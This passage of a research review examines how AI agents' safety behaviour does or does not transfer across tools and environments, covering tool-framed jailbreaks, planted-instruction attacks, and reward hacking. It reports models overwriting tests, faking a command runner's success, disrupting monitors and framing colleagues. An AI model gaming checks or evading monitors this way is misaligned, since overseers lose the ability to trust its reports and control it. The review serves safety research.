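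| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Amount that largely corrected the goal |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | Share of levels with the coin in a random place | 2%, the smallest share above zero that they tried |
| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | Length of the final stretch in which the coin can appear | Last 20% of the level |
| Maze, Langosco and colleagues | Size of the corner region in which the cheese can appear | Only a large region |
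| Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Share of mazes with the cheese away from the corner | About 10% |

One likely reason for the difference is how much reward the agent loses by following the proxy. An agent that runs past the coin and stays at the wall loses the whole reward. A mouse that heads for the corner and then looks around for the cheese loses only time, because the cheese is always in that part of the maze. Langosco and colleagues discounted rewards by 0.1 percent per step, so a detour of 20 steps reduced the mouse's reward by about 2 percent. Such mazes are therefore only mild conflict cases. This explanation is an inference from the set-up, and the researchers were somewhat surprised that the proxy lasted so long.

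How much an agent loses by pursuing the wrong goal can't be the whole explanation. In Cheese in the Corner, the disambiguating mazes had the cheese well away from the corner, much as CoinRun's random coins were often far from the wall, yet these mazes still had to make up about 10 percent of training. Locations may be especially easy to learn in a maze. CoinRun may also have needed far less than 2 percent, since Langosco and colleagues didn't try a smaller share.

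The number of disambiguating levels also matters less if training uses them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that replay the mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In Cheese in the Corner, all of these methods worked with a 1 percent share of disambiguating levels, while standard training failed. Their strongest method, which could also edit mazes and used the exact best possible score, remained robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share they tried, down to 0.001 percent. But when it estimated the best score from past results, it did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests. The agent seldom achieved a high score by chance in the conflict cases, so the method underestimated the best possible score.

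### What the cure says about the cause

In the CoinRun experiments, added data fixed a failure even though the agents had learned a wrong goal, so a fix of this kind doesn't by itself show that an agent lacked training coverage. Another 100,000 levels of the original kind would have given the agents no reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level, and the far larger pool of levels that Shah and colleagues used didn't help either. The agents improved when the experimenters added levels with the coin in other places.

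Training did cover too few coin positions, but a developer would know to add more positions, rather than more enemies or longer levels, only after suspecting that the agent was relying on position.

How far the improvement spreads is more informative. The agent that Shah and colleagues trained on coins in the last fifth of a level also found coins in the other four fifths, where no training coin had been. If it had only learned a habit for cases close to its training, it should have done worse as the coins moved further away. The result fits better with an agent that now pursues the coin itself. In the maze, by contrast, the improvement came gradually as the region grew, so that experiment is weaker evidence of a clean switch between goals.

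Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the goal without giving any reward in the new levels. Their algorithm compared images from 50 levels with displaced coins to the training data and produced two possible rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person chose the coin reward. After more practice with this estimated reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7 percent of levels. A version that pursued the average of both rewards, without the person's choice, got it in 65.4 percent. The difference suggests that some of the failure came from not knowing which goal was meant. But the better agent had also practised on the new kind of level, so the total gain doesn't show how much came from correcting the goal and how much from better coverage. The algorithm belongs to the company where some of the researchers work and isn't public, so the result is hard to check.

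### What does not carry over to language models

In CoinRun, the game detects when the agent touches the coin, so the reward is correct wherever the coin is. For an office assistant, someone has to judge whether an attachment was confidential and whether the recipient was allowed to see it, and those judgments are likely to be least reliable in unusual cases.

The games also had few plausible proxies, and the experimenters could vary the relevant feature directly. Shah and colleagues say a core difficulty is anticipating all the relevant kinds of variety before deployment. They imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic that learns to book restaurants because its user had always liked to meet friends there. Nobody would have thought to vary whether there was a pandemic. Similarly, when Anthropic added tool definitions to Claude's training, it was hard to know in advance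 whether this was more like adding CoinRun levels or moving the coin.

The most important difference between a game agent and a language model is that the game agent has no pretraining prior. A language model with a coverage gap can fall back on purposeful behaviour it learned from general text. It would then meet Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, because its reward would be low and its behaviour would be better explained as an agent's than as a device's, even though its safety training had not taught it a wrong value.

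## The same request in text and as a tool call, and tests on unseen tools

In CoinRun, the experimenters could move the coin without changing the rest of the level. The nearest equivalent for language models is a paired test, in which researchers keep the harmful aim of a request fixed and change only its form, from a chat message to a task the model carries out with tools. Because most safety training takes place in chat, these tests show how much of the safe behaviour carries over to tool use.

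### Matched requests

*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, a study from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, used 1,040 matched pairs of prompts covering 13 kinds of harm. One prompt in each pair states the harmful request directly, and the other expresses it as tool operations. When the prompts set the models up as agents, all three models tested refused the tool versions less often. Refusal rates fell from 85.2 percent for direct requests to 45.0 percent for tool versions with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, from 76.9 to 46.3 percent with DeepSeek-Chat, and from 80.7 to 69.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

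Each request serves as its own control, so differences between topics can't explain the drop. The researchers used McNemar's test, which compares how often a model refused only the direct version of a request with how often it refused only the tool version. The difference was statistically significant for every model. A separate language model checked whether the two prompts in each pair meant the same thing, and judged that they did for all of the seed pairs and 98.9 percent of the pairs expanded from them.

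However, the same intent can be easier to notice in one prompt than in another. The tool versions consist of steps that look legitimate, so a model may comply because it doesn't recognize the harm. The results by category fit this reading. Refusals stayed high for hate speech, where the harm is in the words, while compliance exceeded 50 percent for categories such as fraud and discrimination, where the harm depends on the purpose of the operations.

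*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) separated the effect of tool use from that of prompt wording. The researchers tested five proprietary models that handle images and text, with and without tools, using either a short prompt or one that laid out a structured reasoning loop. Tool use raised the rate of failed refusals by 3.8 percentage points under the short prompt and by 4.2 points under the structured one. Restricting the model to a single zooming tool, which changed what the tools returned, made no difference to refusals. Tool use therefore has a small effect of its own in these models. Rewording may explain a good deal of the much larger drops in the ICML study, although that study also used different models and requests.

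A model's refusals may weaken even if it doesn't call a tool. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) used harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents. Models refused most often in plain conversation, less often when the prompt listed tools, and least often when the request called for a tool action. The models' internal representations also began to shift when the tools were listed, before any explicit instruction to call one.

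To compare chat with tool use, Gupta and colleagues wrote their 2,304 prompts as matched triples. The third version in each triple adds adversarial framing, to separate the effect of having tools from the effect of pressure in the prompt. They counted only the requests that a model had refused in chat, since a model that complies with everything in chat has no safe behaviour to transfer.

### Refusing in words while acting

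Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, checked whether models' words contradicted their actions within a single run. In February 2026 they tested six models in six regulated domains: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Every call to the mock tools returned the requested data, including planted personal data, and the tool descriptions labeled the data as sensitive.

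The researchers ran every scenario with each of three system prompts. The neutral one told the model to use its tools to help the user. The safety-reinforced one added that the model should check that each action was authorized, and should explain its refusal if a request seemed to break privacy rules. The tool-encouraging one told the model to call tools proactively. The researchers collected 17,420 usable runs, including repetitions and harmless control requests.

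They scored words and actions separately. A run was safe in action if the model attempted no forbidden tool call. They checked this with fixed rules instead of a model judge. A run was safe in text if the model's final message contained a refusal and none of the planted personal data. A run that was safe in text but not in action counted as a "GAP". If the model made a forbidden call and its message revealed personal data, the run counted as a "LEAK". The table gives the results for the adversarial requests.

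| Model | No forbidden call: neutral | No forbidden call: safety-reinforced | No forbidden call: tool-encouraging | GAP: neutral | GAP: safety-reinforced | GAP: tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 21% | 7% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 4% | 7% | 1% |
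| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 8% | 6% | 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 7% | 4% | 8% |

Even with the safety-reinforced prompt, the models refused in text but also made a forbidden call in 219 runs. Most models have a low GAP rate partly because they seldom refused. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79.3 percent of the runs in which it refused in text, compared with 7.2 percent for Claude.

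With the neutral prompt, every model had more LEAK cases, in which it failed to withhold the data and also made the forbidden call, than GAP cases, in which its actions contradicted its safe text. LEAK cases ranged from 11 percent of runs for Claude to 57 percent for GLM.

The GAP cases are also harder to interpret because the researchers scored the message that a model wrote after its last tool call. A model that looked up the records, saw what they contained and then declined to pass them on therefore counts as contradicting itself, though it may have noticed the problem only after the lookup. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this and argue that the lookup is itself the violation.

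Claude's lead is hard to interpret. It made no tool calls in 74 percent of its neutral runs, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one tool call, the six models each avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 percent of the time, and the researchers conclude that Claude's advantage comes mainly from avoiding tools. But any call to a data-access tool counted as forbidden in most domains, so excluding runs without calls also excludes most of the immediate refusals. Claude's rate of tool use on the harmless requests would help show whether it was refusing harmful requests or just avoiding tools.

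DeepSeek's odd result under the tool-encouraging prompt has a clearer cause, which is that the prompt somehow made it call tools less often. The share of its runs without any tool call rose from 7 to 35 percent.

### Why both explanations predict the gap

Cartagena and Teixeira propose that models produce text and choose tool calls through partly separate internal processes, and that safety training mostly changes the process for text because people rate text. This is a version of the coverage gap. On this view, the office assistant attaches the client list out of habit, then writes a careful message because its training covered writing careful messages.

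Value misgeneralization predicts the same behaviour. If raters scored only text, the assistant may have learned to keep only what people read acceptable, which covers the message but not the tool call. In some runs, GPT-5.2 replaced sensitive details with "[REDACTED]" in its message while passing the real values in the tool call. The researchers consider this their clearest behavioural evidence for separate processes, but a model that had learned to keep only its visible text acceptable would do the same.

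The researchers' test of software that blocked forbidden calls is weak evidence that safety prompts affect text more readily than tool use. They cite the finding that models attempted such calls about as often with the blocking as without it. But a model found out about the blocking only when one of its calls failed, and by then the run already counted as unsafe, so the comparison could hardly have detected a deterrent. The safety-reinforced prompt clearly did affect actions, raising the share of runs without a forbidden call by 15 to 42 percentage points. This also suggests that lack of skill isn't the main problem, because the same models could avoid many of these calls when reminded.

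A text-to-tool gap therefore shows that a model's safe behaviour depends on the form of the request and of the output, but not why. To find the reason, researchers could tell the model in half the runs that the user sees every tool call, and in the other half add an equally long sentence about something irrelevant. Fewer forbidden calls in the first group would suggest that the model had learned to keep its visible output safe, as a proxy for the intended value. Cartagena and Teixeira compared runs with and without silent monitoring and found no significant difference, but the models couldn't detect the monitoring.

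The results of *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* count slightly against the idea that the model learned a proxy based on who reads the reply, because listing tools in a prompt doesn't change the reader. They don't rule out other proxies, such as "refuse when someone asks for harmful text". An internal shift could occur whether the model lacks a habit or learned a rule that depends on context.

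### New scaffolds and new situations

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young distinguish generalization to new scaffolds from generalization to new situations. Paired tests mainly measure the first, because they add tools while keeping the situation roughly the same. A drop in refusals is therefore mostly a failure to generalize to a new scaffold.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider this the more neglected problem. Among other evidence, they cite an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard reinforcement learning from human feedback to a misaligned model. The model then behaved well in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks. They also point out that agents built on the same model can behave quite differently under different software scaffolds, so a good result with one may not carry over to another.

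New software and new circumstances can each cause a coverage gap, because both take a model outside its training. A proxy usually concerns the situation, such as whether anyone will read the result. If a new scaffold makes the model less safe without changing the situation, that is some evidence for a coverage gap. But many scaffolds also change the situation. For example, a user reads along when an assistant answers one email at a time, but not when it works through a backlog for an hour.

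### Training on file-system tasks and testing on eight other domains

Training studies offer a more direct test of the coverage explanation, because researchers know what they added to the training data. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) built ReDiR, a defence against malicious users who spread a harmful aim over several requests, each of which looks harmless alone. They took their tasks from MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark of 365 such attacks in nine domains. For training, they used 55 of the 70 file-system tasks and nothing from the other eight domains, which include a command-line terminal, a database, the note-taking service Notion and several websites.

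ReDiR adds an encoder to the agent and leaves the underlying model unchanged. Before each action, the encoder reads the conversation and tool results so far and condenses them into eight vectors, which the model receives along with its normal input. To make training examples, the researchers stated each harmful aim openly to the same model and kept the answers that ended the task safely. They then trained the encoder so that its vectors led the model to similar answers when the aim was spread over the original conversation. The training also discouraged changes in behaviour on harmless tasks.

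The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded in the eight unseen domains and in AgentDojo, an independent benchmark with a different kind of attack. In AgentDojo, the user is honest, but an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads while working.

| Model | Eight unseen domains: unmodified | Eight unseen domains: with ReDiR | AgentDojo: unmodified | AgentDojo: with ReDiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
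| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 13.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% | 0.0% | 17.1% | 11.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% | 6.8% | 4.1% | 3.5% |

With ReDiR, attack success was at most 13.3 percent in every unseen domain for every model. Two competing defences used the same 55 tasks, and the better one left attack success at 15.9 to 33.6 percent. ReDiR caused no unnecessary refusals in 50 harmless tasks, although a sample that small can't rule out a rate of a few percent.

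In the unseen domains, the gains show no sign of shrinking with distance from the training data. With Gemma, attacks succeeded more often in the file-system domain, at 12.9 percent, than in the unseen domains, although most of the file-system tasks were in the training set. ReDiR cut attack success by 89 to 100 percent of its original level in the unseen domains, but by only 15 to 37 percent in AgentDojo. A change of tools seems to matter much less than a change in the kind of attack. But AgentDojo also runs on different agent software, so the attack may not be the only reason for the weaker result. ReDiR's examples also trained the model to end a harmful task, whereas an agent that encounters a planted instruction should ignore it and finish the user's job.

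The model could produce safe answers for the training examples when it saw the whole aim at once, so it already had the safe behaviour but didn't apply it to the scattered version. The encoder also worked best with the model's own answers as training targets. In a smaller test with 30 harmful tasks, attack success for Qwen3.5-9B was zero with its own answers and 36.7 percent with answers from another model, Kimi-K2.5. Dai and colleagues attribute this to how closely the targets match the model's normal way of reasoning and acting. ReDiR seems to have extended an existing refusal to a new form of request, which fits a coverage gap. But a model that had learned to refuse only when a single message looks harmful would also have failed on the scattered version.

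### Training against planted instructions

The second study, *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), trained its own agents. It used language models to write the code for simulated workplaces, such as a hotel booking system and a pharmacy database, each with its own records and tools. It used 60 of these environments for training and 28 for a benchmark with 87 tasks and 512 tools. In each environment, an attacker could plant an instruction in a text field that the agent would read while doing an honest user's task.

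The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, first on successful runs in environments without attacks and then by reinforcement learning in environments with attacks. The reward was the agent's score on the user's task minus its score on the attacker's task. An agent couldn't earn the full reward by refusing to act, because it would then fail the user's task. For comparison, the researchers also trained both models in the same two stages without attacks.

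| Model and training | Attack success on the ToolHazard benchmark | Attack success on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 25.1% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained without attacks | 32.4% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with attacks | 22.8% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 36.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained without attacks | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with attacks | 18.1% | 18.3% |

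On the ToolHazard benchmark, attack success for the larger model fell by 18 points after training with attacks and by almost 17 after the same training without them, so most of the improvement can't come from learned resistance to attacks. Training without attacks made the smaller model more vulnerable, perhaps because an agent that is better at using tools is also better at carrying out an attacker's task. The AgentDojo results are better evidence of transfer, since both models improved substantially only when their training included attacks.

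Mou and colleagues also tested whether the training helps against new attack strategies. They trained Qwen3-8B on three ways of presenting a planted instruction and tested it on three others. Attack success was 37.2 percent for the original model, 28.8 percent after training without attacks, 26.9 percent after training on the three strategies and 25.5 percent after training on all six. Training on three strategies therefore improved on attack-free training by less than 2 points, or about five attacks if each of the 87 tasks appeared with all three test strategies. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, so the result is weak support for the researchers' conclusion that robustness transfers to unseen strategies.

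### What "held out" excludes

Both studies describe their test environments as held out or disjoint, but a test can be new in some respects and familiar in others.

| Test | Tools | Subject matter | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDiR, eight unseen domains | New | Mostly new | Same kind, built in the same ways |
| ReDiR, AgentDojo | New | New | Different kind |
| ToolHazard benchmark | Mostly new | Related to training in places | Same six strategies |
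| ToolHazard, AgentDojo | New | Partly related to training | Same kind |
| ToolHazard, three new strategies | Mostly new | Related to training in places | Same kind, presented differently |

The eight unseen domains for ReDiR overlap, so they provide fewer than eight independent tests. Five are websites that the agent operates through the same browser software, and a terminal can do much of what file-system tools do. All the domains in MT-AgentRisk also ran on OpenHands, agent software in which the agent stops with the same "finish" command in every domain. The encoder could therefore learn one response that was correct in every harmful test.

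In ToolHazard, an environment named "EcommerceProductReviewSystem" appears in both the training list and the test list. The shared name doesn't prove that the code or data are the same, but other environments are also similar, such as a system for patient health records in training and one for electronic health records in the test. The same pipeline generated all the environments. One of the new attack strategies also repeats most of the wording of a strategy used in training.

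The transfer is still evidence against narrow memorization of tool names and formats. An agent that had only memorized which file operations to avoid would not have improved in Notion, and one that had memorized the generated workplaces would not have improved on AgentDojo, which other researchers wrote by hand. The results also suggest that developers don't need to collect safety examples for every tool, at least when the same kind of attack recurs.

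### Resisting an attacker and having the right values

In all these tests, an attacker supplies the harmful aim. Suppose the developers of the office assistant train it to ignore instructions hidden in suppliers' emails, and the habit transfers perfectly to databases and shared drives. The assistant could still send the client list on its own initiative because that is the quickest way to settle an invoice and the manager would never notice. Its training taught it whose instructions to follow, but not what to do when causing harm would help it complete an honest user's task.

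ReDiR shows this separation clearly because it freezes the underlying model. The model's weights still contain whatever values it had learned, and the added vectors only steer its behavior. The combined system might behave well in other tempting situations, but tests with malicious users and planted instructions don't measure this.

For some proxies, however, such training does supply data that distinguishes the proxy from the intended value. If an agent had learned to follow any instruction it reads, a planted instruction would put that proxy in conflict with the intended value, and ToolHazard's reward penalizes following the instruction. The value explanation then predicts improvement wherever the same conflict arises, whatever the tools. The coverage explanation predicts the same improvement if transfer depends on similar attacks rather than similar tools, so good transfer to AgentDojo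 fits both explanations.

A more informative test would put an agent with this training in a honeypot evaluation without an attacker, where the agent's assigned task rewards a harmful shortcut. Varying the training environment would also help. ReDiR's training tasks all came from the file system, so its results can't show whether training on databases would help as much with files. That comparison requires a matrix with several training environments.

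## Transfer matrices: training in one environment and testing in the others

To build a transfer matrix, researchers repeat an experiment like that of Dai and colleagues with several different training environments.

### Building and reading a matrix

Suppose the developers of the office assistant want a matrix for email, databases and shared drives. They make three copies of the same model and give each copy safety training in one environment. They then test every copy in all three environments, on tasks that no copy has practised. They also test a copy without the extra training. Each cell is a difference between two unsafe rates:

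Δ(i, j) = U(i, j) − U(0, j)

U(i, j) is the assistant's unsafe rate in environment j after training in environment i, and U(0, j) is the untrained copy's rate in the same environment. If U(i, j) − U(0, j) is negative, training made the assistant safer in environment j.

The diagonal cells, where i and j are the same, show how much training in an environment changes behaviour in that environment. If email training hardly changes behaviour in email, we should expect little from it elsewhere. The other cells measure transfer. Each row shows how widely the effects of one kind of training spread, and each column shows how easily training elsewhere changes behaviour in one environment. Some environments leave more room for improvement than others, so it also helps to divide each cell by the diagonal cell in its column. This gives the gain from training elsewhere as a share of the gain from training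 in the environment itself.

The untrained copy isn't always a sufficient baseline, because any further training can change how safely a model acts. A better control is a copy that gets the same amount of training in the same environment, but without the part meant to improve safety. The ToolHazard experiments included this control.

The amount of training also has to match across rows, because stopping at a different point can change a cell's value greatly. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026), a small language model learned to break stated rules because doing so earned more reward on a quarter of its training tasks. In test runs on one task, it broke the rules for more reward 18.8 percent of the time at an early stage of training and 97.9 percent of the time after 128 training updates.

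Finally, a safety matrix needs a matching matrix for task skill. An assistant may stop leaking customer records only because it can no longer use the database. *Countdown-Code* (2026) took models that had learned to cheat in a small testbed and tested them on two other sets of programming problems. The models cheated less on the harder set. The researchers suggest that cheating successfully is harder there and, if so, the lower rate is not a sign of better values.

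### What a skill matrix looks like

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a full matrix for skill. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in five text environments. The agent buys products online in WebShop, answers questions with a search engine in SearchQA, crafts Minecraft items in TextCraft, does household tasks in ALFWorld, and moves around a grid in BabyAI. The table shows how many points each kind of training added to the larger model's score out of 100.

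| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +4.7 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 | −3.2 |
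| Untrained score | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |

Training raised scores by an average of 41 points in the environment where the agent trained and 3.4 points in the others. So even when developers reward a skill directly, most of the gain doesn't transfer to other environments.

Transfer depended strongly on the target environment. Training in any other environment raised the BabyAI score by 6 to 13 points, but no training elsewhere changed the SearchQA score by much more than 2. Xi and colleagues think BabyAI and TextCraft are easy targets because they require little background knowledge. ALFWorld and SearchQA accept only exactly valid actions and give little feedback; ALFWorld answers every invalid action with "Nothing happens." A developer who tested transfer only on BabyAI would see much more of it than one who tested only on SearchQA.

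The matrix is also far from symmetric. SearchQA training added 18.5 points in WebShop, but WebShop training added only 2.1 in SearchQA. Part of this ninefold difference arises because WebShop had more room for improvement. As shares of the gain from training in the target environment itself, the two figures are 32 and 14 percent, which is about a twofold difference. The rest may come from what the agents learned. The untrained agent tended to paste the whole instruction into WebShop's search bar, while the agent trained on SearchQA had learned to search for the key details. Neither environment sets a proxy against an intended value, so the asymmetry does not come from a wrongly learned value.

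Individual cells are unstable. Six of the 20 off-diagonal cells have opposite signs for the two model sizes. Xi and colleagues attribute the larger model's drop in WebShop after training in BabyAI to its reliance on the list of available actions that BabyAI shows at every step. But the smaller model trained with the same list and gained 13 points in WebShop, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

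Transfer also depends on earlier training. Agents that trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft than agents that trained in the reverse order. A commercial model goes through many stages of training before anyone adds safety tasks, so a transfer matrix measured from one starting model may not hold for another.

### Reward hacking in one place and then another

Most transfer matrices that measure good or bad conduct concern reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. Researchers deliberately leave flaws in some training environments, let a model learn to exploit them, and test it in environments with different flaws. The two explanations for unsafe agents have counterparts here. The model may have learned particular tricks, which it uses in environments that resemble its training,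 or it may have learned to value a high score, in which case it should cheat wherever it detects that cheating would work.

In 2024, researchers ran an early experiment of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They wrote eight sets of multiple-choice tasks in which the highest-scoring answer was dishonest or otherwise undesirable. They used four sets for training, which included tasks that rewarded flattering a user's opinions, and held out four that involved more serious conduct. In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote five answers to every training question in a batch, and the researchers trained it further on the highest-scoring answer to each. By the end, it chose these undesirable answers 2.6 times as often on the held-out sets as it had before training. The increases ranged from 1 percentage point in a set about an email assistant to 19 points in one about selecting code.

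The researchers trained on all four sets together, so this is one row of a matrix. The model could reason before answering, and it increasingly reasoned about what the user believed and how a grader would judge the answer, which is some evidence that it had learned something more general than individual tricks. But when the researchers trained the model on flattering answers alone in other runs, hacking didn't rise in either the code set or the email set. Training on honest, harmless answers also raised the hacking rate in most of their set-ups, perhaps by weakening the model's existing safeguards. The untrained model was therefore a poor baseline, and some of the 2.6-fold rise may have come from further training itself.

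Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained models on one of three kinds of hacking at a time: sycophancy (giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees), padding answers to make them longer, and code gaming (writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem). Training on code gaming alone raised sycophancy from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, and training on sycophancy alone raised code gaming from 4.2 to 28.3 percent.

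These are large effects between tasks that look very different, and they run in both directions. But the starting figures come from a model before any reinforcement learning. Comparing the cheating model with a copy given the same amount of training to write honest code would show how much of the extra sycophancy came from learning to cheat. Beigi and colleagues also rewarded the cheating models for evading a detector as well as for scoring highly, which may have encouraged a more general strategy than ordinary training would.

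### Varied exploits and an uneven spread

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that individual hacks are instances of one general strategy. They think a model learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and looks for places where satisfying the evaluator is easier than doing the task. They expect this strategy to transfer, and to grow into deception and the concealment of intentions.

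A July 2026 experiment created favorable conditions for such a strategy to form. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a large, varied set of coding tasks with flawed scoring. Earlier studies had mostly included one to three exploits that always worked, so a model could memorize them. In this experiment, the exploits differed between tasks, and many required the model to examine the particular problem. Nobody told the models about the flaws.

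Both models learned to hack. They overwrote tests, copied expected outputs into their answers and did calculations before a timer started. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. In one environment where it couldn't overwrite the tests, it replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success.

The hacking then spread to some held-out environments. Both models attempted hacks more often in a chess environment, on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, and on School of Reward Hacks, whose prompts openly describe a flawed way of grading. In another test, a model could speed up a calculation by using more processors than it was allowed. Its hacking rate rose steadily during training, and it found an exploit that the researchers had not expected.

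Little changed in the other environments. In one maze task, the model could open a file containing the scoring rule, which was easy to game. The model seldom looked for the file, but when it found it, it gamed the rule successfully. In a number-guessing task, the trained models rarely came across the most rewarded action, but they took it when they did. Because one environment closely resembled the training, the researchers expected hacking in every run, but that didn't happen.

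The researchers also tested for broader misconduct, such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, using six tests from an earlier Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Scores stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitoring system, both before and after training. A prompt added during training that called hacking evil and forbade it lowered the hacking rate only briefly and did not change these scores.

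Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the smaller GPT-OSS 20b in some of the same environments and found similarly uneven results. Hacking rose from 3 to 38 percent on the ImpossibleBench tasks built from programming puzzles. It rose only slightly on those built from real software repositories, even though these are also coding tasks, and on School of Reward Hacks.

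### Would a general drive produce even gains?

The July researchers conclude that their models learned a set of exploits rather than a general drive for reward. Hacking rose where the task resembled the training or where the grading was obvious. They argue that a general drive for reward would have increased hacking fairly evenly wherever there was a score to game.

The argument depends on how often a model finds the exploit. Let f be the chance that the model discovers it in a given run, and u the chance that it uses an exploit it has discovered. The observed hacking rate is f × u. Suppose training creates a general drive to use exploits, which raises u from 10 to 90 percent in every environment and leaves f unchanged. The hacking rate then rises by 72 percentage points where f is 90 percent but by only 8 where f is 10 percent, even though u rose by the same amount in both.

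The maze and number-guessing results fit this alternative, since the models mostly used the exploits they found. The researchers also raise it, and note that a slight penalty for long answers in training may have discouraged exploration. But a strong drive for reward should make a model search harder, and these models often stopped after trying the first exploit they thought of. If they have a general drive for reward, it is weak and doesn't lead them to look for opportunities much.

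For a more direct test, researchers could describe the exploit to the trained and untrained models in every held-out environment, without recommending it, so that neither has to search for it. They could then compare how often each model uses it. A large and similar gap in all environments would point to a general drive. If the gap were large only in coding tasks, the toolkit explanation would be more plausible. The untrained models are needed for comparison because they might also take an easy reward once they had seen it.

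Whether gains are even across environments also depends on whether they are measured in odds or percentage points. Suppose training multiplies the odds of hacking by seven in every environment. A rate of 5 percent then rises to 27 percent (a gain of 22 points), 50 percent rises to 88 percent (38 points), and 95 percent rises to 99 percent (4 points). Khursheed and colleagues point out that GPT-OSS 20b already hacked often on School of Reward Hacks before training, so part of the small gain there may be a ceiling effect.

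The researchers offer two more alternatives. Almost all of their training environments were software tasks, and the models hacked far more on software tasks than on others. A drive that is general in principle could have formed only around software, though it would then be hard to distinguish from a toolkit. However, hacking also rose on the non-software parts of School of Reward Hacks, which counts against this idea.

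They may also have trained too little, and Kimi in particular was hard to train. Early measurements can mislead. Shen's figure rose from 18.8 to 97.9 percent, although that was on the same kind of task as the training. It would help to measure hacking in the held-out environments at several points during training. If it is still rising there after it has levelled off in the training environment, a longer run might produce a more general drive.

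The uneven gains are therefore evidence against the model having a strong drive to hunt for flaws everywhere. They don't rule out a weaker general preference for reward, which would matter more in a model better at finding exploits.

### Different models and different seeds

MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported a much wider spread, in which models that learned to hack Anthropic's own coding environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, which anyone can download. Their coding tasks had three exploits. In some runs, the prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. In others, the researchers first trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing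 the exploits.

All four models learned to hack under most settings when the exploits were in the prompt, but only the Olmo models did with the documents alone. The table shows how these models then behaved in the misalignment tests. The two seeds are repeats of the same training with different random choices.

| Model and seed | Average over all six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
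|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

In the first run, a single test accounts for more than four fifths of the total, which the average does not show. If the agent had become more prone to misconduct in general, the misconduct should appear in more of the tests. The even-gains argument therefore counts against that reading too, with the same reservations about difficulty and scale.

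Golechha and colleagues also trained copies in the same environments with the exploits disabled. For Olmo 32B, the models that learned to hack were significantly more misaligned than these copies. For Olmo 7B, the difference was less clear because the copies had also become more misaligned, without hacking. The documents had already made two of the four models more misaligned before reinforcement learning began. When the researchers accidentally combined documents and prompts, three models became more misaligned, but GPT-OSS 120b became less so even though it had learned to hack.

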